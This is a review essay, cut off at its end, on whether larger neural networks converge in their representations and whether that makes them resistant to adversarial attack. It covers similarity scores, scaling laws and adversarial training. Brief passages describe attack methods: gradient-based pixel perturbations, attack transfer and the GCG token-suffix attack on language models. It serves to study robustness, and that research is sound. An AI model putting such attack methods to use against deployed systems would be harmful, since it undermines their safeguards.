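# Does Representational Convergence with Scale Bring Adversarial Robustness?

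## What do convergence, robustness and natural abstraction mean?

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to agree more closely on which inputs are similar as the networks become larger or more capable. Adversarial robustness is a network's resistance to inputs that someone has optimized to make it fail. Convergence does not guarantee robustness, although it would be reasonable to expect them to increase together, since both seem to depend on how well a network represents the content of its inputs. For example, two large vision models may agree closely on which photographs resemble each other, yet both may label a cat "toaster" after pixel changes that a person would barely notice.

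*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that tiny changes to an image, chosen to maximize a classifier's error, could fool both that classifier and a second network trained on a different part of the data. Large models still have this weakness. The attack in *XSPA* (2026) alters only the pixels along a thin X across the image. It cut the accuracy of a small image encoder, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, to 30%, and that of the largest encoder tested, EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14, to about 64%.

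Two models can make the same mistake, then, but they don't always. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) tuned almost empty images until an encoder represented them much like a chosen target. Images tuned against one version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, succeeded 93.9% of the time on that version, but only 1.1% of the time on another CLIP model and 0.6% on DINOv3, an encoder from a different family.

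### Comparing two representations

A representation is the vector of internal activations that a model computes for an input. A readout, usually the final layer, turns that vector into a label or a score. The individual numbers in the vector can't be compared directly across models, because one model may use 768 of them and another 1,024, in no common order. Researchers instead compare how each model relates inputs to one another.

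Representational similarity is a score for how alike two models arrange the same inputs. Measuring it usually starts with each model's kernel, a table with one entry for every pair of inputs, giving the similarity of their vectors. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It defines each kernel entry as the inner product $K(x_i,x_j)=\langle f(x_i),f(x_j)\rangle$, where $f$ is the representation. Rotating all of a model's vectors together leaves every entry unchanged.

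One such score, the mutual nearest-neighbour score, is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose two models each represent the same five photographs as arrows of equal length on a flat page. Each arrow is then fully described by its angle, and a smaller gap between angles means greater similarity. For each photograph, we find the $k=2$ nearest others in each model and count how many the two models have in common.

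| Photograph | Angle in model A | Two nearest in A | Angle in model B | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0° | dog, horse | 30° | dog, horse | 2 of 2 |
| Dog | 10° | cat, horse | 20° | cat, horse | 2 of 2 |
| Horse | 25° | dog, cat | 0° | dog, cat | 2 of 2 |
| Truck | 70° | toaster, horse | 85° | toaster, cat | 1 of 2 |
| Toaster | 90° | truck, horse | 65° | truck, cat | 1 of 2 |

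The score is the average shared fraction, $(1+1+1+0.5+0.5)/5=0.8$. With so few photographs, much of this agreement would arise by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two unrelated representations of $n$ inputs score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which here is 0.5. The chance level is much lower in real comparisons. It was about 0.01 when Huh and colleagues compared vision models using 1,000 images and $k=10$.

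The other score that comes up constantly is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. It subtracts the averages from both kernels, giving $\bar K_A$ and $\bar K_B$, multiplies them entry by entry, sums the products and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle \bar K_A,\bar K_B\rangle}{\|\bar K_A\|\,\|\bar K_B\|}$$

For the five photographs, CKA is about 0.67, compared with roughly 0.27 if we shuffle one model's photographs at random. The horse is the animal closest to the machines in model A and the furthest from them in model B. This reversal affects the neighbour score only in the last two rows, whereas CKA takes every pair of photographs into account.

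Which score is better depends on what one wants to know. Huh and colleagues preferred neighbours because the exact distance between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. But comparing neighbours is a weaker test. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a model could stretch its distances unevenly without changing their order, which would keep every neighbour set intact while its CKA with another model fell. They rank agreement on neighbours near the bottom of their criteria and agreement on all distances at the top. None of these scores measures the readout, so two models can have very similar representations and still give different answers.

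### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed by optimization so that a model errs although the correct answer has not changed. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon .$$

Here $f$ stands for the whole model, including the readout, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ caps the size of the change. The norm $p$ determines how that size is measured, so budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. The $\ell_\infty$ norm caps the change to each pixel value separately, so a budget of 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale lets every value change by up to 8. The $\ell_2$ norm caps the length of the change as a whole,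 so an attacker can concentrate most of the change in a few pixels.

An attacker can solve the problem approximately by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and brings the image back inside the budget after each step.

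Text has no pixels to adjust, so attacks on language models need a different kind of budget. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) used an attack called GCG, which appends ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to a prompt and uses gradients to guide replacing them one at a time.

Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or none and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. An attacker without access can still build an adversarial example against a different model and try it on the target. When this works, it is called attack transfer, and it is one reason to care whether models resemble each other.

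Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of initially correctly classified inputs that the model gets wrong after the attack. If a model gets 90 of 100 images right, and still gets 45 of those right under attack, its robust accuracy is 45% and the attack success rate is 50%. Howe and colleagues use attack success rate because it separates a lack of robustness from a lack of ability, which matters when the models differ greatly in size.

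Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model. A weak attack makes it look too high, and NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defenses that stronger attacks later broke. Measured accuracy can also be too low, though by less, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label is no longer correct. A human study in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that this happened to about 10% of attacked images. Human accuracy on attacked images is therefore about 90%, and a model that matched people would score about the same.

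The standard defense is adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the inputs the attack finds. If each attack takes ten gradient steps, each training update takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. Adversarial training also protects only against the changes the budget allows. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' best network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack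 and more than 64% under weaker black-box and transfer attacks. Below, "undefended model" means a model that has had no adversarial or safety training.

### Optimized inputs and ordinary change

In a milder sense, "robustness" means performing well under distribution shift, such as fog, a new camera, or text from an unfamiliar source. The inputs differ from the training data, but nobody used the model to choose them. Performance under distribution shift is averaged over the new inputs, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst input within the budget.

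The gap between the two can be enormous when inputs have many dimensions. For example, a toy model might score an image by a weighted sum of its pixel values, with all the weights equal in size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, most of the movements cancel, and the score typically shifts in proportion to the square root of 150,528, or about 388. An attacker who chooses every direction can make all 150,528 movements add up, which shifts the score about 388 times as far without changing any value by more than $\epsilon$.

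Mądry and colleagues saw a similar effect in real networks, which are not weighted sums. They ran many attacks on the same image, each within the same budget, and found that the loss stayed considerably higher along the whole line between two successful attacks than at a random point within the budget. A network can therefore withstand a lot of noise and still be easy to attack. Part of the explanation may be non-robust features, which are input patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse.

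### What "scale" refers to

Much of the confusion about whether scale brings robustness comes from using "scale" to mean several quantities. The literatures on convergence and robustness tend to measure it differently. Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision models by their performance on a set of other tasks, which is a measure of capability. Howe and colleagues plotted attack success against the number of parameters.

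Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and "size" here means how many there are. Developers often increase size and training data together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The Pythia language models are useful because all ten, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the same collection of about 300 billion tokens. The Qwen2.5 models were trained on 18 trillion tokens. Howe and colleagues found that robustness differed less between sizes within Qwen2.5 than within Pythia, and suspect that the huge dataset is part of the reason.

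Adversarial-training compute is the processing used to solve the nested problem above. It depends on the number of adversarial examples as well as model size. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples than small ones to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute, because each example took more processing. Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute, against both undefended and adversarially trained models.

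Compute spent at answering time is the newest of these quantities. A reasoning model can work through more intermediate steps before it replies, with its parameters unchanged. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two OpenAI reasoning models think for longer, without adversarial training for the tasks. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that more thinking made models less robust when the attacker had access to the reasoning steps. The experiments in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggest that the kinds of scale also interact, with extra thinking helping most when a model is already fairly robust. A finding about one of these quantities therefore does not necessarily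 apply to scale in general.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, each with its own position and velocity. Someone who wants to know how the air will affect a thermometer across the room needs only its temperature, pressure and volume. Collisions scramble the molecular detail so thoroughly that it carries no usable information about anything far away, but they preserve conserved quantities such as total energy. Any person or machine trying to predict how gases behave therefore has good reason to arrive at the concept of temperature.

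The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in the 2021 post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, generalizes from cases like this. It holds that most physical systems have a compact summary of the information that matters far away from them, that everyday human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. These summaries are called natural abstractions. If the hypothesis is right, an AI system's concept of a tree should be close to ours even if nobody builds it in.

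*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a formal version of natural abstraction. Take two well-separated chunks of gas at thermal equilibrium, with molecular states $X_1$ and $X_2$. Their temperature $T$ meets two conditions. It can be worked out from either chunk alone (redundancy), and once it is known, the state of one chunk gives no further information about the other (mediation): $P(X_1,X_2\mid T)=P(X_1\mid T)\,P(X_2\mid T)$. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about the chunks, and each has an internal variable that accounts for everything the chunks have in common. If one agent's variable meets both conditions, the other's must contain all the information in it. If both variables meet them, each determines the other. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately, but some systems may have no variable that meets them.

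Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues' work as evidence that concepts converge in practice. This inference needs care because it involves four different claims, and evidence for one may not support the next.

1. Models agree with each other. This is what similarity scores measure.
2. Models agree because they track the world. They might instead share a training set and its quirks. If nearly every boat in the data floats on water, two models may agree perfectly and both be wrong about a boat in a garage.
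3. Models agree with people. A model could pick up a real regularity for which humans have no concept, or divide up familiar things along different lines.
4. The agreement survives optimization. Optimization pressure is the strength of a search for inputs or outcomes that score highly on some measure, and an adversarial attack is a direct way to apply it to a learned concept. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth hoped that precise specifications of human concepts would hold up here, so that an AI system optimizing for a strawberry on a plate would produce an actual strawberry on an actual plate, although others dispute whether natural abstractions promise that much.

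## Do representations converge as models grow?

Separately trained vision models closely match in which images they represent as similar, and more capable models match more closely. The representations of different language models also closely match. It is much less certain whether vision and language models are becoming more alike, and most of the recent debate has been about this question.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

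"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", by Huh and colleagues, started the current debate. They expect networks to converge on one statistical model of reality even when their training objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images and text) differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave. Photographs and captions are like shadows cast by the same events, so a network that models either well enough should recover the structure behind both.

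They give one candidate for what that structure might be. Imagine a world of separate events, in which every possible observation, whether an image or a piece of text, corresponds to exactly one event. A contrastive learner trains by telling pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, its representation $f$ settles so that

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+\text{constant}.$$

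The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of $a$ and $b$, which is high when two things occur together more often than by chance. If dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leads in 10%, and both in 5%, they occur together five times as often as by chance, which gives $\log 5\approx1.6$. In this idealized world the co-occurrence rates are the same for images as for text, so a vision model and a language model end up with the same kernel. Real data don't meet this condition, because a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and a photograph can't easily convey an abstract idea such as a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof strictly covers only the ideal case, and suggest that the information two modalities share may limit how similar their representations can become.

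For the first of their two pieces of evidence, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with each other. They grouped the models by performance and computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group, using photographs of places. Representations were more similar within the high-performing groups than within the low-performing ones. The models also differed in architecture, objective and training data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size. Earlier work that they review had already found that larger image classifiers were more alike than smaller ones.

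The second part compares vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images paired with their captions. Huh and colleagues gave the images to the vision model and the captions to the language model, then scored how often an image's nearest neighbours matched its caption's. Language models that predicted web text better had higher scores with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP models, which learn from images and captions together, had the highest scores with language models, but those scores fell somewhat after further training on image classification. More detailed captions also raised the score.

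Even so, the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. With $k=10$, this means that an image and its caption share between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours on average, well above the roughly 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between this score and 1 is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

### How width and depth inflate similarity

Gröger and colleagues object that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. They identify two causes.

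One is width, the number $d$ of values in each representation vector. Suppose two models assign unrelated random vectors to the same $n$ inputs. We might expect a CKA near zero. But every input is very similar to itself, so both kernels have large entries on the diagonal, and these line up however unrelated the models are. The entries off the diagonal are random, and they shrink relative to the diagonal as $d$ grows. With independent random values, CKA comes out at about

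$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

For 1,024 inputs, this is 0.43 with vectors of 768 values and 0.89 with vectors of 8,192 values, although the two models share nothing in either case. When $d$ is small compared with $n$, the expression is close to $d/n$, which is the order of the chance term that Gröger and colleagues derive. The values in a real representation are correlated, so it behaves as if it had fewer dimensions, and the inflation is smaller. The inflation also affects models that are partly similar. In a mathematical example from Gröger and colleagues, the measured CKA of two such models approaches 1 as $d$ grows with $n$ fixed, whatever their true similarity. The nearest-neighbour score is largely free of this inflation because its chance level, $k/(n-1)$, doesn't depend on $d$.

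The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model corresponds to which layer of a language model, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Models with 12 and 24 layers give 288 pairs, while models with 40 and 80 layers give 3,200. The highest of 3,200 noisy scores tends to be higher than the highest of 288. Large models are usually both deeper and wider, so the best match is chosen from more scores, and each score has a higher baseline.

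Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems with a permutation test:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $s$.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each one goes with a random image, using the same shuffle for every layer, and find the highest score again. Any similarity that remains is due to chance.
3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times, and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
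4. Report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$.

For example, suppose a pair of small models has a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30, while a pair of large models has a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.27, so the large models no longer appear more similar to each other than the small ones do.

They applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, and measured how strongly each score rose with the language model's capability. The table gives the correlation before and after calibration.

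| Similarity score | Correlation with capability, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for the diagonal | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration roughly halves the trend in linear CKA, leaving a correlation of 0.45, and barely changes the neighbour scores. All 204 pairs were more similar than chance on both kinds of score, so the dispute is only about whether overall similarity grows with capability.

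Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that is sensitive only to the exact distances between very close inputs, and found almost no agreement between models beyond chance. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which implies it.

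### Is the convergence only local?

Two replies from autumn 2026 dispute parts of this. In the more damaging one, Shi and colleagues show that taking the maximum over layers before calibrating can itself remove a trend, because the chance level of that maximum rises with a model's effective dimension. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). They could predict the drop from each model's own features, without information about how the models related to each other. When they compared fixed layers instead, either midway through the language model or at the end, and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. Raw CKA is poor evidence for global convergence, and the fall from 0.86 to 0.45 isn't good evidence against it, so the question is still open.

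The other reply concerns the contrast between local and global similarity. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that the neighbour score and CKA differ in two ways. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, they built a global score that ignores exact distances. It uses each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and measures the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, this score still tended to rise with capability. When they also required the shared links to have similar lengths, agreement weakened and the trend flattened, and the same happened with nearest neighbours. They argue that the important distinction is between relations and distances, and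 that relations converge both locally and globally.

The second half of that conclusion seems poorly supported. Every spanning tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The tree score is thus mostly a nearest-neighbour score with $k=1$. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but no trend with size was established. Taken together, the two replies show that agreement on neighbours rises with capability on this dataset and that agreement on exact distances is much weaker. Nobody has yet shown convincingly whether the large-scale arrangement is converging.

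### What happens with more data

All of these comparisons used only about a thousand items, so the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph are the closest 1% of the collection and may not be very close. If the collection contains only a few cars, any two models that recognize cars will pick the same ones as neighbours of a car photograph.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested how the score changes when models search for neighbours in much larger collections, keeping the same 1,024 images and captions as queries. They compared DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or text, with the language model OpenLLaMA. When the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with $k=10$, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with $k=1$. Given millions of candidates, the two models might find sensible but different neighbours. The vision model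 might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one that mentions the same make of car. At a million items with $k=10$, agreement was also no longer linked to language-model capability.

When Koepke and colleagues set $k$ to 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew, and the link with capability returned. In a collection of a million, however, the closest 1% is 10,000 items, which is too many to be a local neighbourhood. Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement in Gröger and colleagues' results is agreement about broad categories, which looked local only because the collection was small.

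To test this more directly, they used ImageNet, a large set of photographs with class labels, and had a Gemini model write detailed captions. They measured agreement as the rank correlation between two models' lists of pairwise distances. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of the agreement among vision models. With CKA, which gives most weight to the broadest differences between inputs, the figure was 83–92%. When they kept only the three broadest directions of variation in each representation, the rank correlation was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the finer ones. Each model used the finer directions consistently, so they weren't noise. Longer captions increased agreement only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't explain the whole gap.

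This supports the claim that the modalities share coarse structure and organize the details differently. Results within a single ImageNet class fit the claim less well. Differences between broad categories can't contribute there, yet agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the level between vision models. That proportion is higher than for the full ordering, so some of the shared structure must be finer than the class labels.

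Shi and colleagues reply that the score falls at least partly because the test compares the models over shorter distances as the collection grows. If $k$ stays at 10, the ten nearest neighbours get closer as items are added. They also find, as others have, that the score is nearly stable when $k$ grows in proportion to the collection. They are right that the fall doesn't mean the models have become less alike, since the models haven't changed. But the result still counts against the stronger form of the Platonic hypothesis, because two models with the same representation would agree on neighbours at every distance, and these models stop agreeing at short distances.

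Koepke and colleagues themselves also identify a flaw in the nearest-neighbour score. In one experiment they added more and more images for each caption, and the score with $k=10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA on the same data stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. The score fell because the images' nearest neighbours were increasingly other images with the same caption, which it counted as disagreement. Low scores on messy real-world data can therefore overstate how much two modalities differ.

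Finally, Koepke and colleagues challenge Huh and colleagues' prediction that better language models would continue to align more closely with vision models. They fitted a line relating capability to alignment for the 19 language models in the original study, then checked whether it predicted the alignment scores of 36 newer ones on the original 1,024 images. When they measured capability by tests of arithmetic, science, general knowledge and logic, the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average, and alignment had levelled off. The trend partly continued when they used two measures closer to what language models train on, predicting text and choosing plausible sentence endings.

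It isn't clear how much this levelling off shows. Every vision model tested was a version of DINOv2, and if DINOv2 itself limits the score, better language models can't raise it further. Koepke and colleagues saw the same levelling off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but they did not test newer vision models alongside newer language models. The language models, such as Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20B, were openly released ones from 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

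### Agreement within one modality

Studies of adversarial robustness usually compare image models with each other, or language models with each other. The case for similar representations is much stronger for these pairs than for an image model paired with a language model.

When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to a million items, two sizes of OpenLLaMA still agreed on the single nearest neighbour about 60% of the time, and two sizes of DINOv2 agreed 35% to 45% of the time. Some of this agreement is expected, because models from the same family share a training recipe. DINOv2 and CLIP, which do not share one, agreed less, but as the collection grew their agreement was also far more stable than that between vision and language models. Scores fell by at most a factor of two within a modality, compared with a factor of about 50 between modalities. Comparing distances on ImageNet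 gave similar results. The rank correlation was about 0.95 for vision models from the same family and 0.82 between DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. Language models from different families ordered the captions within each class almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

Within one modality, the evidence that agreement rises with scale is thinner than the evidence that it is high. It rests mainly on Huh and colleagues' 78 vision models. Koepke and colleagues add some support, having found that pairs involving small vision models tended to agree less about neighbours. Gröger and colleagues' 204 pairs don't test this, because each matched a vision model with a language model. They did find that the chance level of CKA rises with width among real vision models too, so raw CKA alone can't show that larger vision models are more alike. The 78-model result probably isn't an artefact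 of width, because it used nearest neighbours, for which the chance level is tiny.

Agreement scores also depend on how many images of each category the collection contains. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of vision models scored between 0.48 and 0.68 on mutual nearest neighbours with one image per ImageNet class, and between 0.73 and 0.82 with twenty. When the collection contains nineteen other beagles, any competent model will place beagles in all ten of the positions nearest to a beagle photograph. Some of the agreement between vision models therefore reflects their ability to recognize the same categories, which we already knew from their accuracy.

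A similarity score cannot establish that models agree because they have captured the structure of the world. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an old problem from the philosophy of mind. Suppose an internal state occurs when a model is shown a dog, and also when it is shown a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light". Two models with the same state would score as perfectly similar in either case. Landau and Keren argue that deciding what the state represents requires knowing how the rest of the model uses it. Shared data could also account for some of the agreement. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that there is good evidence for shared structure across text, images, sound and brain recordings, but note that all of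 the data come from humans living on Earth.

It seems safe to say that capable models of the same modality agree closely on which ordinary inputs are alike, and this agreement probably grows with capability, at least among vision models. Vision and language models share broad categories, and their agreement on these rose with capability up to roughly the models of 2024. The evidence doesn't establish that vision and language models are heading for a single common representation, or that models in general are converging on the exact distances between inputs.

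These scores are also all averages over ordinary inputs, such as Wikipedia images, photographs of places and captioned ImageNet pictures. Even if two vision models agreed about every photograph in such a collection, their score would not show whether a small change to one photograph could move its representation close to those of unrelated images, such as pictures of toasters.

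## Do larger vision models resist adversarial attack better?

Larger undefended vision models don't resist white-box attacks any better than smaller ones, at least at the attack strengths researchers normally use. Both lose almost all their accuracy. Adversarially trained models become more robust with size, but size alone adds only a few percentage points of accuracy under attack. More varied training data combined with longer training adds considerably more.

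### Undefended models

A small change to a photograph can greatly change its representation. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes an attack on DINOv2 that is not tied to any particular task. The attack searches for pixel changes that push the representation away from the original, and it easily makes the two vectors almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity close to zero. Classification and segmentation (labelling every pixel) both failed completely on the attacked images.

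Larger versions of DINOv2 do not resist attacks any better. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reports attacks on three sizes, from 21 million to about 300 million parameters, with a budget of 3/255, meaning each pixel value could change by at most 3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100%, fell below 1.6% for all three sizes under every attack. CLIP is just as fragile. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested OpenAI's large ViT-L/14 version, which classified 76.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly but none when attacked with a budget of 4/255.

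Undefended models differ from one another only at much smaller budgets. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), a small transformer, ViT-S/16, had 77.6% accuracy on ordinary images. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, its accuracy fell to 55.4% under attack at a budget of 0.001 and to 1.0% at a budget of 0.01. The smaller budget is about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so the rounding involved in saving the image in an ordinary format would remove the attack. Convolutional networks pretrained on collections of up to about a billion images were no more robust than small ones without that pretraining.

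The X-shaped attack in *XSPA* looks like an exception, since it hurt the largest encoder much less than a small one. The attack can alter only a few of the pixels, so the result suggests that size may help when the attacker is tightly constrained. But the two encoders also came from different training projects, which may explain some of the difference.

### Natural changes are a different test

Larger models do cope better with input changes that aren't optimized to fool them. Some papers also call this adversarial robustness, which makes the literature look more contradictory than it is.

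*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. The test images were photographs overlaid with coloured patterns, photographs corrupted in various ways, and artistic versions of the same objects, all made without access to any model's gradients. Attack success rate fell by 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in parameters and by 3.2 points with each tenfold increase in training images. Larger models also tended to have larger training sets (correlation 0.59), so these simple fits don't separate the effect of model size from the effect of data. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, followed closely by DINOv2-L.

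DINOv2-L is also one of the three models whose performance fell to almost nothing under attacks with a budget of 3/255. *Beyond Classification* (2025) found the same contrast in a single set of experiments, in which DINOv2 withstood blur, JPEG compression and conversion to greyscale but collapsed under ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks.

Conversely, adversarial training can make a model worse at handling natural variation, so a good score on one kind of robustness is poor evidence about the other. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), robust versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP on most tests of natural variation. The drop can be very large on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong. In Wang, Xie and colleagues' comparison, ordinary CLIP-L/14 classified 70.8% of these photographs correctly, while two versions that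 other researchers had adversarially trained at 4/255 scored 19.8% and 23.7%.

### How adversarial training scales

Early evidence suggested that larger models resist attack better. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) adversarially trained very deep image classifiers. Increasing depth from 152 to 338 layers raised robustness by 2.4 points, while the same increase raised a conventionally trained network's accuracy on ordinary images by only 0.5 points. Robustness kept improving up to 638 layers. Xie and Yuille argued that adversarial images are more complex than ordinary ones, so a network deep enough for ordinary training still underfits them.

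Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how far this could go. They adversarially trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, with between 36 million and 266 million parameters. They varied the loss function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the network also saw a million synthetic images. They then sorted the runs into 19 bands by training compute, took the most robust network in each band, and fitted

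$$\text{robust accuracy (\%)}=50.86\times C^{0.01},$$

where $C$ is compute. They measured accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard combination of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack. The exponent is tiny. Ten times as much compute multiplies robust accuracy by $10^{0.01}\approx1.023$, which turns 60% into 61.4%.

They also trained a second model to predict a network's robustness from its settings. The most informative settings were the use of synthetic data, the loss function and the number of parameters, and the number of parameters mattered more when synthetic data was available. There is some reason for caution about the exact numbers, because when they followed a published recipe with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58%, they got 59.92%. By their own law, a hundredfold increase in compute would not close that gap.

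Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues went further in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by including the quality of the training images in the law. They generated synthetic CIFAR-10 images with several diffusion-type models, then trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million of them. If the synthetic images were indistinguishable from real ones, the fitted loss would be

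$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48,$$

with $N$ parameters and $D$ training images. A separate fit converts loss into robust accuracy, as $1.2575-0.7496L$. As $N$ and $D$ grow without limit, $L$ falls to 0.48 and robust accuracy levels off at 89.8%, which is the predicted plateau near 90%. Real generators are imperfect. For the best one they used, the constant rises from 0.48 to about 0.56, and the plateau falls to about 84%.

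The law implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images, and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their largest run, with 366 million parameters and 500 million images, reached 73.71% at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

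### What a few more points would cost

We can use the fitted constants to calculate the extra compute needed to raise robust accuracy from 74% to 77% for a network trained on images from the best of these generators.

1. Converting accuracy back into loss gives 0.690 at 74% and 0.650 at 77%.
2. About 0.561 of this is the floor that no amount of compute removes. The removable part therefore has to fall from 0.129 to 0.089.
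3. If model size and data grow in the best proportion, the removable part shrinks as compute to the power $-0.117$, which comes from combining the two exponents as $0.24\times0.23/(0.24+0.23)$. The compute must therefore grow by a factor of $(0.129/0.089)^{8.5}\approx23$.

Going from 77% to 80% would take more than 150 times as much compute again, because less removable loss remains. With perfect synthetic images, going from 74% to 77% would take only about six times as much, so better data could greatly reduce the compute needed. Debenedetti and colleagues' law gives a factor of about 50 for the same step, but this factor is very sensitive to the law's exponent, which they report to only one significant figure.

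Both laws come from one family of networks and one set of tiny images, so these factors are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates. Even so, scaling these methods seems unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take around $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100-class GPUs.

### Attacked images that no longer show the original object

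Part of the remaining error comes from attacked images whose original label is no longer correct, because the benchmark still counts any other answer as wrong.

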